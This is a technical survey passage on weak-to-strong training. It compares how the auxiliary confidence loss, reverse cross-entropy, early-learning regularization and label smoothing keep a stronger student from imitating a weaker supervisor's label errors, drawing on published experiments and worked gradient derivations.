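However, Burns and colleagues used weak-label stopping in their main language experiments, with or without the confidence loss. The rise from 25% to nearly 80% therefore shows what the loss adds to a stopping rule, not that a developer could do without one. They plot the best, weak-label-stopped and final PGR for the language tasks and conclude that the loss substantially reduces overfitting. The reduction they quantify, from 15 points to about 5, compares two stopping rules, so a student trained without early stopping could lose more.

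The agreement results may be closer to a test without early stopping. Burns and colleagues describe the students as trained without it when they discuss these results, but write in their training details that the language experiments used it. If the agreement results come from final checkpoints, the loss limited imitation through the end of training, though training lasted only two epochs.

### Other ways to reward confidence

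Burns and colleagues also tried adding terms that reward a student for moving its probability away from 0.5, such as the squared term $-(p-0.5)^2$ and the entropy of the prediction. Both helped in preliminary experiments that trained only a linear classifier on the student's internal features, but they generally did worse than the confidence loss when the whole model was fine-tuned. Burns and colleagues also had negative results when the classes were highly unequal or when they didn't use the rebalancing that the moving threshold provides.

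The derivatives suggest a reason. Each term pushes the logit of a student that favours class 0 further down, with the following strength before any weighting:

| Student's probability for class 1 | Squared term | Entropy term | Hardened prediction | Opposing pull of a 0.9 weak label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

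At a probability of 0.45, the student is close to changing its answer. The squared and entropy terms have almost no effect there, since they mostly act on students that are already fairly sure. The push from the hardened prediction is strongest at that point and, with equal weights, exactly balances the push from the weak label. A developer could give the squared and entropy terms more weight, and Burns and colleagues caution that they didn't tune every method fully.

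They also tried a loss whose target is proportional to the product of the supervisor's and the student's probabilities for each class:

$$\text{target} = \frac{qp}{qp + (1-q)(1-p)}$$

The target's logit is the sum of the student's current logit and the supervisor's. For example, if the weak label is 0.9 and the student predicts 0.3, the target is 0.79. The target is always closer than the student's current prediction to the answer the supervisor favors. So if the student can adjust an example's logit independently of other examples, its prediction keeps moving toward that answer until it is certain.

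However, a confident student moves more slowly under the product loss. With a step size of 0.5, a student that starts at 0.05 changes its answer on the fifteenth step, compared with the ninth under plain cross-entropy. A student that starts at 0.3 changes its answer on the fourth step under both losses. The product loss therefore delays a confident student's imitation of errors but does not prevent it.

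In preliminary experiments on two language tasks, the product loss consistently beat plain training but performed poorly compared with the confidence loss. A version that used the geometric mean of the two probabilities gave no improvement. Its target averages the two logits, which makes the weak label the fixed point, as in plain cross-entropy. One practical advantage of the product loss is that it needs no threshold, so it doesn't depend on the other examples in the batch. Burns and colleagues suggest that it might also extend to tasks where the model generates text.

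### Tests with open models

EleutherAI compared the confidence loss ($\alpha = 0.5$) with plain cross-entropy on its usual pair of models. It processed one example at a time, so it set the threshold at the median of the student's 32 most recent predictions. It trained for three epochs with LoRA and used weak-label stopping.

The confidence loss beat plain cross-entropy on 16 of 21 datasets. EleutherAI checked whether the average improvement could be due to chance, using one-sided tests and so testing only for an improvement. A paired t-test gave p = .135, and a Wilcoxon test, which ranks the differences by size, gave p = .079. EleutherAI calls this weak evidence of a small positive effect.

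Counting only wins makes the evidence look stronger, since 16 or more wins out of 21 would occur by chance about 1.3% of the time. Tests that also consider the size of the differences give higher p-values because the differences tended to be larger on the datasets where the loss did worse. The loss may therefore help a little on most tasks and hurt noticeably on a few.

A small effect at this scale doesn't contradict the original results. EleutherAI roughly estimates that its models fall in a region where Burns and colleagues also saw little difference between the losses. The estimate assumes that training computation grows with the square of model size. The student would then have used about 256 times as much computation as the supervisor, whereas computation varied by a factor of ten million across the GPT-4 family.

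*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* compares the losses with a larger student, Qwen-14B, and two supervisors, GPT-2 and Qwen-1.8B. It uses three tasks from the original set, which are SciQ (science questions), BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and CosmosQA (commonsense reading). All models trained for two epochs. The table gives PGR in percent. Its last column covers reverse KL divergence, a loss that measures how far the student is from the supervisor but swaps the two models' roles in the standard KL divergence.

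| Supervisor | Task | Plain training | Confidence loss | Product loss | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | SciQ | 46 | 61 | 59 | 48 |
| GPT-2 | BoolQ | 4 | −11 | −16 | 6 |
| GPT-2 | CosmosQA | 21 | 27 | 28 | 31 |
| Qwen-1.8B | SciQ | 45 | 59 | 58 | 50 |
| Qwen-1.8B | BoolQ | 18 | 33 | 32 | 34 |
| Qwen-1.8B | CosmosQA | 21 | 21 | 36 | 31 |

The confidence loss improved on plain training by at least 6 points in four of the six rows and made no difference in one. On BoolQ with the GPT-2 supervisor, it left the student less accurate than its supervisor (62.2% versus 64.9%). The plain student had reached only 65.9%, so nearly half of its disagreements with the supervisor were wrong. Protecting disagreements helps little in such a case. With the stronger supervisor, the same loss raised PGR on BoolQ by 15 points.

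A wide gap between the models doesn't guarantee that the auxiliary confidence loss will help. GPT-2 is much further from Qwen-14B than Qwen-1.8B is, yet the loss hurt performance on one of GPT-2's tasks. The effect depends on how often the student is right when it disagrees with its supervisor, which a developer can't measure without true labels.

The product loss was about as good as the confidence loss here, and considerably better in the last row. This result is more favourable than Burns and colleagues found in their preliminary tests. The paper's own selective method had the highest PGR in all six cases, but it also needs questions with true answers.

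### Reversing the weak-label term

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, tested two versions of the confidence loss on CAI-Harmless, with GPT-2 models as supervisors and students. They trained for one epoch on 4,000 weakly labelled pairs, in batches of 16. They chose $\alpha = 0.2$ to limit the noise the confidence term would add in such small batches. At this value, the term can protect a student's answer only when the weak label gives the opposite answer a probability of up to 0.625, so it does almost nothing about the supervisor's confident errors. The confidence loss improved accuracy slightly.

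In the other version, Yao and colleagues replaced the weak-label term with reverse cross-entropy, which swaps the student and the supervisor:

$$\mathrm{RCE} = -p\log q - (1-p)\log(1-q)$$

Its derivative with respect to the student's logit is

$$-\,p(1-p)\,\log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

When the weak label is 0.9, reverse cross-entropy pulls a student at 0.3 with a strength of 0.46, compared with 0.6 for ordinary cross-entropy. For a student at 0.05, the figures are 0.10 and 0.85. Reverse cross-entropy removes most of the imbalance that makes ordinary cross-entropy pull hardest on confident disagreements. But its pull never changes direction, so without a confidence term the student ends up certain of the supervisor's answer.

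With the confidence term, a student that favours class 0 can keep its answer indefinitely if

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \ge \frac{1}{2}\log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

At $\alpha = 0.2$, this holds for weak labels up to 0.62, almost the same limit as with ordinary cross-entropy. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the limit is 0.88, whereas ordinary cross-entropy would protect the answer against any label.

The reverse version consistently gave more accurate students than the ordinary one, averaged over three runs. Since the limits at $\alpha = 0.2$ are so close, the improvement probably comes from the student learning the supervisor's errors more slowly within that epoch. The advantage might disappear with much longer training.

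Yao and colleagues prove a theorem about students fully trained with reverse KL divergence and no confidence term. If only the student's last layer is trained, and that layer could represent the true answers, the student's error is at most the supervisor's error minus the remaining disagreement between them. The student therefore can't end up worse than its supervisor. But if it is flexible enough to copy the supervisor exactly, no disagreement remains and the theorem guarantees no improvement.

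The theorem also requires that averaging any two predictors available to the student gives another available predictor. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, point out that ordinary classifiers usually violate this condition because they convert their outputs into probabilities with a nonlinear function.

### A confidence-adaptive loss

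Xu and colleagues derive an inequality that doesn't need the condition. On average, the student's cross-entropy error is at most

$$\text{supervisor's error} - \text{RCE} + \text{entropy of the student's predictions} + \epsilon$$

where RCE is the reverse cross-entropy between the models and $\epsilon$ is a remainder. Lower entropy makes the bound tighter, and they take this as support for losses that make the student more confident.

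The support is limited because RCE minus the student's entropy measures any disagreement with the supervisor, including exaggeration of the supervisor's answer. If the supervisor gives a class a probability of 0.9 and the student gives it 0.99, the measure is 0.07, even though the student is only more confident in the same answer. The inequality guarantees an improvement only if $\epsilon$ is smaller than the disagreement. Xu and colleagues prove that $\epsilon$ vanishes in an example with ridge regression and a very large student, but they do not prove this for classification.

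They propose a confidence-adaptive loss that uses reverse cross-entropy for the 5% to 30% of examples on which the supervisor is least confident, and ordinary cross-entropy for the rest, because students trained with ordinary cross-entropy learn little from labels near 0.5. When they shrank all weak labels towards 0.5 without changing which class they favoured, students trained with ordinary cross-entropy lost accuracy quickly, while those trained with reverse cross-entropy stayed accurate even when the labels were almost uniform.

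This loss treats uncertain labels in the opposite way to the confidence loss. Under the confidence loss, a student can keep its own answer against a weak label of 0.6 even at $\alpha = 0.2$, whereas reverse cross-entropy moves the student fully to the supervisor's answer if training is long enough. The confidence-adaptive loss makes better use of the information in the supervisor's labels but does not protect the student from the supervisor's errors.

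Xu and colleagues compared both losses with plain cross-entropy on 17 combinations of dataset, supervisor and student. They used GPT-2 and Qwen models for text and self-supervised vision models for ImageNet, a large image dataset. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, across the combinations for each dataset.

| Dataset | Combinations | Confidence loss | Confidence-adaptive loss |
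|---|---|---|---|
| CAI-Harmless | 6 | −0.1 | +0.3 |
| HH-RLHF (helpful answers) | 6 | +0.6 | +1.0 |
| Amazon Polarity (product reviews) | 3 | +0.5 | +0.8 |
| ImageNet | 2 | +0.7 | +1.7 |

The confidence loss beat plain cross-entropy in 11 of the 17 combinations, and the confidence-adaptive loss beat the confidence loss in 16. Most differences were below one point, on test sets of 4,000 pairs for the two dialogue datasets and 1,000 examples for the reviews. The largest improvement from the confidence loss was 1.7 points, on HH-RLHF with a Qwen-1.8B supervisor and a Qwen-14B student. The figures for both losses are the best results over several settings, which gives them an advantage in the comparison with plain cross-entropy.

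The warm-up was one of these settings. Xu and colleagues tried lengths of 20%, 50% and 100% of training and say that the confidence loss needs careful tuning of this phase, but they don't report how accuracy varied with it. In their printed formula, unlike the original, the weight that rises from 0 is on the weak labels, so the student would begin by training entirely on its own hardened predictions. This may just be a notation error. If their code does the same, the loss reinforced the student's answers before the student had learned the task, and the comparison is weak evidence about the original schedule.

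### How long these students trained

All of these tests used short runs, and each used a fixed number of epochs for a given task.

| Experiment | Maximum $\alpha$ | Epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues, language tasks | 0.5 or 0.75 | 2 |
| EleutherAI | 0.5 | 3 |
| *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* | Usually 0.5 | 2 |
| Yao and colleagues | 0.2 | 1 |
| Xu and colleagues | 0.5 or 0.75 | 1 for dialogue, 2 for other text tasks |

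None of these experiments varied training length while using the confidence loss. Yao and colleagues and Xu and colleagues kept their runs short to limit overfitting, so they measured their small gains when accuracy under plain training had had little time to decline. To test whether the loss prevents the decline or only delays it, researchers would have to train the same students for many more epochs, keep the number of warm-up updates fixed, and measure accuracy on true labels throughout.

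## Early-learning regularization

Early-learning regularization (ELR) compares the student's prediction with a running average of its past predictions on the same training example, whereas the auxiliary confidence loss compares it with the student's current answer. ELR can therefore pull a student back after it has started to adopt a wrong label. Liu and colleagues designed it for image classifiers after observing that these learn from the correct labels before memorizing the wrong ones. They proved this pattern only for a linear classifier.

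### The loss and its gradient

Let $\mathbf{p}$ be the student's probabilities for all classes on one training example, and let the target $\mathbf{t}$ be the running average of its earlier probabilities. The loss for that example is

$$L = \mathrm{CE}(\mathbf{p},\mathbf{q}) + \lambda \log\big(1 - \langle \mathbf{p},\mathbf{t}\rangle\big)$$

where $\mathbf{q}$ is the label and $\lambda$ now stands for the strength of the added term. The inner product $\langle \mathbf{p},\mathbf{t}\rangle$ multiplies the two probabilities for each class and adds up the results. It is close to 1 when prediction and target both put nearly all their probability on the same class. The logarithm is then a large negative number, so agreement with the target lowers the loss.

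Each time the example comes up in training, which is once per epoch, the algorithm updates the target:

$$\mathbf{t} \leftarrow \beta\,\mathbf{t} + (1-\beta)\,\mathbf{p}$$

With $\beta = 0.7$, the newest prediction makes up 30% of the target, the one before it 21%, and the one before that about 15%.

The gradient treats the target as a constant. According to Lemma 2 of the paper, the derivative with respect to the logit of class $c$ is $p_c - q_c + \lambda g_c$, with

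$$g_c = \frac{p_c}{1-\langle \mathbf{p},\mathbf{t}\rangle}\sum_k (t_k - t_c)\,p_k$$

In the running example, the student gives classes 0 and 1 the probabilities (0.7, 0.3), and the weak label wrongly gives class 1 a probability of 0.9. Suppose the student used to be a little more confident, so that the target is (0.8, 0.2). The inner product is $0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62$, and the added term for class 1 is

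$$g_1 = \frac{0.3}{0.38}\times(0.8-0.2)\times 0.7 \approx 0.33$$

The cross-entropy derivative is −0.6, so $\lambda \approx 1.8$ cancels the wrong label's gradient. With $\lambda = 3$, the total derivative is about +0.39, and the student moves towards class 0 despite the label.

### Where training settles

If the student's prediction stops changing, the target catches up with it. With two classes, $g_1$ then simplifies to $\tfrac12 - p$, where $p$ is again the probability of class 1, and the derivative becomes

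$$(p - q) + \lambda\left(\tfrac12 - p\right)$$

If a student can adjust this example's logit independently, the formula gives a threshold. Below it, the student becomes increasingly certain of class 0 regardless of the label, and above it, increasingly certain of class 1.

| $\lambda$ | Threshold, weak label 0.6 | Threshold, weak label 0.9 | Threshold, hard label 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None | None |
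| 2 | 0.40 | 0.10 | None |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.42 |

"None" means that the student always ends up adopting the weak label. ELR therefore protects a student's answer permanently only if $\lambda$ is more than twice the weak label's probability and the student is confident enough in the answer. The confidence loss with $\alpha = 0.5$ protects every answer, including one the student barely favours. Protecting only confident answers could be an advantage if the student's confident disagreements with the weak label are right more often than its hesitant ones.

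At $\lambda = 3$, the running example's 0.3 is exactly on the threshold. The target of 0.2, which reflects the student's earlier, more confident predictions, tips it towards the right answer.

When $\lambda = 1$, $p$ drops out and the derivative is $\tfrac12 - q$. Every hard label then produces a gradient of magnitude one half, no matter how confident the student is. Under plain cross-entropy, if the student predicts 0.05, a wrong label produces a gradient nineteen times as large as a correct one does. Because the gradients are equal in size with $\lambda = 1$, a majority of correct labels continues to outweigh the wrong ones on the features that examples share. But a network that can fit each example separately would still memorize the wrong labels if it trained for long enough.

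### Why the logarithm matters

Liu and colleagues wanted the regularizer to weaken the wrong labels and to keep the correct ones active after the student has fitted them. The table compares ELR with two alternatives for a student that correctly gives class 1 a probability of 0.05, while the target lags at 0.1. Positive numbers are pushes towards the true class, and $\lambda$ is 3 throughout.

| Added term | Push from a correct hard label | Push from a wrong hard label |
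|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | −0.95 |
| KL divergence from the target | −0.10 | −1.10 |
| Inner product without the logarithm | 0.16 | −0.84 |
| ELR | 0.86 | −0.14 |

With ELR, the gradient from the correctly labelled example is about seventeen times as large as under plain cross-entropy, and the gradient from the mislabelled one loses most of its size. Liu and colleagues plotted the same quantities for a real network and found the same pattern. The added term cancelled the gradient from wrong labels and compensated for the vanishing gradient from correct ones.

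The inner product $\langle \mathbf{p},\mathbf{t}\rangle$ alone is too weak because its derivative contains the factor $p(1-p)$, which comes from converting logits into probabilities and shrinks to zero as the student becomes certain. Taking the logarithm divides the derivative by $1-\langle \mathbf{p},\mathbf{t}\rangle$, which shrinks at a similar rate, so the regularizer's gradient does not vanish.

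A penalty on the KL divergence between target and prediction has the derivative $\lambda(p - t)$, so its push depends on the distance between the two, whereas the direction of ELR's push depends on which class the target favours. Because the target is an average, it usually lags behind a student that is becoming more confident, and the KL penalty then pulls a correct prediction of 0.05 back towards a target of 0.1. Once the target catches up, the penalty disappears, which leaves the weak label as the fixed point. The KL penalty is soft bootstrapping with a mixing weight of $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ and a delayed target.

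On CIFAR-10 with 40% random label noise, adding a small KL penalty did not change memorization compared with cross-entropy. A larger penalty delayed memorization, but the network first overfitted its own early predictions, both correct and incorrect, and then still memorized the wrong labels.

*Temporal Calibrated Regularization for Robust Noisy Label Learning* (2020) proposes penalizing the cross-entropy between a network's current predictions and those of the previous epoch. The paper reports that replacing the previous epoch's predictions with a long running average made overfitting easier. It also slowed early learning, because poor early predictions stayed in the average. Whether averaging helps therefore depends on the penalty that uses the average.

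### What the averaging contributes

Liu and colleagues also trained with plain cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 with 40% random label noise, keeping the running averages of the model's predictions but dropping the regularization term. The averages, which serve as targets, eventually came to match the wrong labels and became less accurate. A running average reflects only recent predictions, so it needs the regularization term to keep the student's new predictions accurate.

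The regularization term also needs its target to be a running average of predictions. With $\beta = 0$, the target is just the current prediction, and accuracy at 60% noise fell to 38%. Accuracy varied little across other values of $\beta$ as long as the average was long enough.

The collapse probably happens because, with $\beta = 0$, the term starts to reinforce the network's guesses at the first update. With a positive $\beta$, the targets start at zero and reach only $(1-\beta^k)\mathbf{p}$ after $k$ passes with a constant prediction $\mathbf{p}$. This works as a warm-up, much like the rising $\alpha$ of the confidence loss. On CIFAR-100, Liu and colleagues also raised $\lambda$ from nearly zero over 40,000 updates.

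The warm-up is slow. The next table assumes $\beta = 0.7$, $\lambda = 3$ and a student whose probability for class 1 stays at 0.05. It also assumes that the hard label is wrong and pulls with a strength of 0.95.

| Passes through the data | Push from the ELR term |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 1.03 |
| Many | 1.35 |

The regularization term doesn't outweigh the label until around the tenth epoch. That is early in a 120-epoch run, but most weak-to-strong students train for only one to three epochs.

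### Results on noisy images

Liu and colleagues trained ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 for 120 epochs and on CIFAR-100 for 150. The table gives test accuracy at 40% noise. The last column is for runs in which the learning rate dropped gradually and jumped back to its maximum every ten epochs.

| Dataset | Noise | Cross-entropy | ELR | ELR, restarting learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Symmetric | 81.88 | 89.15 | 91.43 |
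| CIFAR-10 | Asymmetric | 80.11 | 90.12 | 90.35 |
| CIFAR-100 | Symmetric | 48.20 | 68.28 | 68.43 |
| CIFAR-100 | Asymmetric | 42.74 | 73.26 | 73.73 |

These gains of 7 to 30 points are far larger than those from bootstrapping with a fixed mixing weight. They also grow with the noise. On CIFAR-10, ELR added 4 points at 20% symmetric noise and 20 points at 80%.

The curves show the effect of training length better than the final accuracies do. The network eventually memorized the wrong labels when trained with cross-entropy, but not when trained with ELR, where its accuracy on both correctly labelled and mislabelled images remained high.

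The falling learning rate alone probably doesn't explain why the network avoided memorizing the labels. The rate dropped by a factor of 100 after epoch 40 and again after epoch 80, so the network could hardly change in the last third of the run, whatever the loss. But cross-entropy led to memorization under the same procedure. The restarting schedule is stronger evidence, because it repeatedly returned the learning rate to its maximum over 150 epochs, giving the network many chances to memorize the labels, and accuracy was higher. These results don't establish what would happen after thousands of epochs. For the asymmetric noise on CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues used $\lambda = 1$, and at that value the network should eventually fit a single example's label.

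A stronger version, ELR+, adds mixup, a second network that supplies the targets, and averaging of the weights over time. In the ablation on CIFAR-10, these additions together raised accuracy from 90.8% to 93.7% at 40% symmetric noise and from 72.5% to 88.6% at 80%. Liu and colleagues report ELR+ both for a checkpoint chosen on a validation set and for the best checkpoint on the test data, which gives a rough measure of how much the stopping point still matters:

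| Symmetric noise on CIFAR-10 | Checkpoint chosen by validation | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| 50% | 93.8 | 94.8 |
| 80% | 91.1 | 93.3 |
| 90% | 75.2 | 78.7 |

Part of each difference comes from luck in picking the best of many measurements, so a badly chosen checkpoint probably hurts performance by less than the full difference.

Four students at KTH, Galatolo, Nilsson and colleagues (2021), independently tested ELR in *Using Early-Learning Regularization to Classify Real-World Noisy Data*. They trained the same network with cross-entropy and with ELR. On CIFAR-10 with 20% symmetric noise, accuracy was 72.3% with cross-entropy and 84.9% with ELR. By epoch 50, the network had memorized almost all the wrong labels under cross-entropy, but only a small fraction of them under ELR.

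However, ELR also gained 5 points on CIFAR-10 without label noise (88.9% compared with 83.8%), so some of the gain at 20% noise must have another cause. One possible cause is a poorly tuned baseline, since Liu and colleagues report 90.7% for cross-entropy even with 10% of the labels wrong. On CIFAR-100, where the cross-entropy baseline looks more normal, ELR lost 1.7 points without noise and gained 9.3 points at 20%.

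The students also tried ELR on product photographs from CDON, a Scandinavian online shop that estimates 10% to 20% of its products are in the wrong category. They had no corrected labels for testing. Their best model, which also used an optimizer that favours flat regions of the loss, matched the shop's labels on 93.4% of test images. If at least 10% of those labels are wrong, a perfect classifier would match at most 90%, so the model must have repeated some of the shop's mistakes on images it had never seen. But the subset they used may have had cleaner labels than the shop as a whole.

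### When a model supplies the labels

ELR can preserve a correct answer only if the student has already reached it. If the target favours the wrong class, the calculation above works in reverse, and the loss preserves the error even when the label is correct. So the method depends on the student reaching the right answers, and the targets reflecting them, before the student learns the supervisor's errors.

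Randomly flipped labels are an easy case for early-learning regularization. The closest test with errors made by a model is *When Source-Free Domain Adaptation Meets Learning with Noisy Labels* (Yi, Xu and colleagues, 2023). They took classifiers trained on one kind of image, such as computer renderings, used them to label another kind, such as photographs, and trained on those labels. The supervisor's errors are systematic, since it can be wrong on nearly every image in some region of the input space. Yi and colleagues prove that several losses designed for noisy labels fail in such regions, because they rely on the correct label always being the most likely one.

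Accuracy under cross-entropy nevertheless rose above the accuracy of the labels for the first few updates and then fell back. This period was so short that Yi and colleagues had to measure accuracy after every batch. A method that corrects the labels once per epoch did much worse than ELR. ELR also did much worse with $\beta = 0.99$, because its targets then change too slowly.

With a suitable $\beta$, ELR produced students that were much more accurate than their supervisors:

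| Benchmark | Supervisor | Student trained with ELR |
|---|---|---|
| Office-Home | 60.2 | 67.3 |
| DomainNet | 61.0 | 73.8 |
| VisDA (renderings to photographs) | 46.6 | 74.6 |

The averages hide large differences between classes. On VisDA, the supervisor recognized only 6.3% of knives and 8.0% of trucks, while the student recognized 97.1% of knives but only 4.3% of trucks. The labels were about equally wrong for both classes, so a developer could not have predicted from the supervisor's accuracy which class early training would correct.

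Yi and colleagues also prove that early learning can occur when the supervisor's errors are systematic. In their model, two classes form clusters around opposite points, and the supervisor mislabels every input that lies too close to the boundary between them or on the wrong side of it. If fewer than half of the labels are wrong and the clusters are tight enough, a linear student correctly classifies most of the mislabelled inputs at some point early in training.

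This is encouraging, but the proof does not cover the hard part of weak-to-strong training, which is that a large language model can usually imitate the small model supervising it, including its errors. The student in the proof is a linear classifier, which can switch its answer only once along the line between the clusters. Reproducing the supervisor's errors along that line would take several switches, so the student can't imitate them even if doing so would lower its loss.

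The experiments also don't show how a more capable student would behave, because each student started as a copy of its supervisor and had the same architecture.

### Fine-tuned language models

Rączkowska, Osowska-Kurczab and colleagues (2024), in *AlleNoise*, tested ELR on a language model trained with real labeling mistakes. Their dataset contains about 500,000 product titles from the online marketplace Allegro in 5,692 categories. Users or sellers had put 15% of the products in the wrong category, and experts determined the right one. For comparison, Rączkowska and colleagues also created artificial errors at the same rate. They fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, a pretrained multilingual text model, for ten epochs and reported the last checkpoint, so the results show how each loss performs without early stopping.

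| Wrong labels | Cross-entropy | ELR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.85 | 74.81 |
| Random category | 71.97 | 72.15 |
| Next category in the list | 71.92 | 73.21 |
| Neighbouring category in the shop's hierarchy | 71.77 | 73.07 |
| Category the model tends to confuse with the true one | 70.75 | 72.02 |
| Real mistakes | 63.71 | 63.72 |

ELR was the best method tested on the three types of artificial category-dependent noise, where it recovered between 30% and 45% of the lost accuracy. The real mistakes lowered accuracy much more, by about 11 points. ELR recovered none of that loss, and no other method did noticeably better.

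Rączkowska and colleagues also measured how often the model gave the wrong label to mislabelled products it had not trained on. They call this memorization, but it is imitation in the sense used here because the errors are on new inputs. The rate stayed close to zero for random and next-category errors, but for real mistakes it climbed throughout training with every method, up to 70%.

They suspect that the main problem is a group of categories in which most labels are wrong. For example, sellers often list safety shoes as derby shoes or ankle boots, so the model sees few safety shoes with the right label. The wrong labels push the model towards the wrong answer from the first step. ELR's target then records that error, so ELR has no correct earlier prediction to return to.

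Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues (2022) similarly found in *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?* that methods for handling noisy labels don't always improve BERT, an older pretrained language model, and sometimes make it worse.

### Using ELR on weak-to-strong students

No known published work tests ELR in weak-to-strong training. Researchers have borrowed other losses, such as reverse cross-entropy, from work on noisy labels, but ELR's results come from image classifiers, most of them trained from scratch, and from the product titles.

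The CIFAR results are good evidence that ELR can prevent memorization over a hundred epochs or more when most labels of each class are right. They provide little evidence about imitation. The results on renderings and photographs suggest that ELR can also stop a student from learning a model's systematic errors, provided that the student corrects them within the first few updates. The results on product titles suggest that students don't always correct them that early.

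Short training also limits ELR. EleutherAI trained its students for three epochs. With the settings in the table above, ELR would then offset only 0.21 of the 0.95 pull from a wrong hard label. In a single epoch, the student sees each example once, so the target contains no earlier prediction to return to. Burns and colleagues saw accuracy on reward modeling start to fall before the end of the first epoch, and ELR in its standard form could hardly have prevented that.

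On Clothing1M, a set of shop photographs, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained network for ten epochs and reached 72.9% accuracy, compared with 69.1% for cross-entropy. This is a weaker counterexample than it first appears, because each epoch had only 2,000 batches of 64 images, so the network saw each of the million images about 1.3 times on average. For most images, the target was a fraction of the current prediction, and the added term did little more than mildly reward confidence. The cross-entropy figure also came from an earlier paper, so differences in training setup may explain part of the gain.

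A developer could make the targets form faster by dividing them by $1-\beta^k$, which removes the effect of starting at zero. This would also remove the warm-up, so the term would reinforce the student's first guesses, as it does with $\beta = 0$. That may be less of a problem for a pretrained student than for an untrained image classifier, because the pretrained student's first predictions are sometimes good. The developer could instead train for more epochs. In the simulations of Oh and colleagues with plentiful data, a student passes through a phase in which it contradicts every wrong label. Targets formed during that phase would be correct, but targets formed later would preserve whatever errors the student has picked up by then.

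Most weak-to-strong tasks have two classes, and the inner product in ELR has to include both. *Noise-Adaptive Regularization for Robust Multi-Label Remote Sensing Image Classification* (2026) adapts ELR to satellite images that can have several labels at once by adding a separate term $\log(1 - p\,y)$ for each class, where $y$ takes the place of the target. Such a term can only raise a probability. If it were applied to the single output of a two-class student, its derivative in the running example, with $y = 0.2$, would be about −0.04, so the regularizer would push the student towards the supervisor's error.

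## Label smoothing

The auxiliary confidence loss and ELR both use the student's own predictions to decide how much a weak label should count. Label smoothing ignores the student's predictions and moves every label the same fraction of the way towards a uniform guess:

$$w \;\to\; (1-\varepsilon)\,w + \frac{\varepsilon}{K}$$

Here $w$ is the probability the label assigns to a class, $K$ is the number of classes, and $\varepsilon$ is the smoothing rate. With two classes and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a hard label of 1 becomes 0.9 and a hard label of 0 becomes 0.1.

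### Confidence stops growing, but the answer still flips

Under plain cross-entropy, no finite logit minimizes the loss on a hard label, so the student's confidence keeps growing as long as training continues. A logit optimized directly from 0 with a step size of 0.5 reaches about 6.2 after 1,000 steps and 10.8 after 100,000. Label smoothing of 0.2 stops it at 2.2, where the student's probability is 0.9.

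In the running example, smoothing changes the wrong weak label from 0.9 to $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.1 = 0.82$ and the derivative from −0.6 to −0.52. The student's probability then rises from 0.30 to 0.36, 0.41, 0.46 and 0.51, so its answer flips on the fourth step, as it does without smoothing. The probability settles at 0.82, so the student's final answer is still wrong.

A higher smoothing rate doesn't help. With two classes, smoothing multiplies the label's distance from 0.5 by $1-\varepsilon$, so the label stays on the same side of 0.5 for any rate below 1. *Does label smoothing mitigate label noise?* (Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point for any number of classes, where the most probable label stays the most probable. If every example had its own logit, smoothing could never overturn a weak label, so any gain in accuracy has to come through the weights that examples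 share.

### Shrinking the weights

Lukasik and colleagues suggest that smoothing works like a penalty that shrinks the weights. For a linear model with squared loss and centred data, they show that smoothing multiplies the fully trained weights by $1-\varepsilon$.

This explains the lower confidence better than it explains any gain in accuracy. Unlike a ridge penalty, smoothing shrinks all directions equally. As with dropout in the linear model, this leaves the sign of the output unchanged, so a classifier that uses only the sign would have the same accuracy curve as before.

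Label smoothing could have more effect under cross-entropy, because the gradient depends on the student's confidence. Suppose that updates from wrong labels lower the logit of a correctly labelled example by 1. The example's own gradient, which raises the logit again, is then only 0.003 if the student's probability for the right class was 0.999, but 0.13 if smoothing had held that probability at 0.9. Correct labels would therefore counteract wrong ones sooner with smoothing, although the more confident student's logit has further to fall before its answer changes.

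Lukasik and colleagues also give a small example with logistic regression. They drew two well-separated clusters and flipped 5% of the labels in one, which moved the boundary towards that cluster. Smoothing gradually moved the boundary back to the best position, and so did a weight penalty. However, only a small minority of the labels in that cluster were wrong.

### Experiments with random wrong labels

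Label smoothing has the same average effect as adding uniform random noise to the labels, so it isn't obvious that it should help when they are already noisy. Lukasik and colleagues tested whether it does by randomizing 20% of the training labels. They trained two image networks for 64,000 steps (about 164 epochs) and repeated each run five times. The table shows test accuracy.

| Dataset and network | Cross-entropy | Smoothing, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ |
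|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | 80.44 ± 0.63 | 83.95 ± 0.18 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-56 | 77.98 ± 0.24 | 80.98 ± 0.48 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-32 | 57.06 ± 0.38 | 60.70 ± 0.28 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-56 | 54.93 ± 0.37 | 59.04 ± 0.53 |

Accuracy rose by 3 to 4 points in every case, and higher smoothing rates raised it further. On ImageNet the gain was smaller, from 70.86% to 71.55% at the best smoothing rate.

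They also looked at what ResNet-32 had learned about its own training images on CIFAR-100:

| $\varepsilon$ | Correctly labelled images: right answer | Mislabelled images: right answer | Mislabelled images: wrong label reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.8% | 39.9% | 17.9% |
| 0.1 | 88.0% | 48.6% | 12.3% |
| 0.2 | 88.3% | 53.0% | 8.3% |

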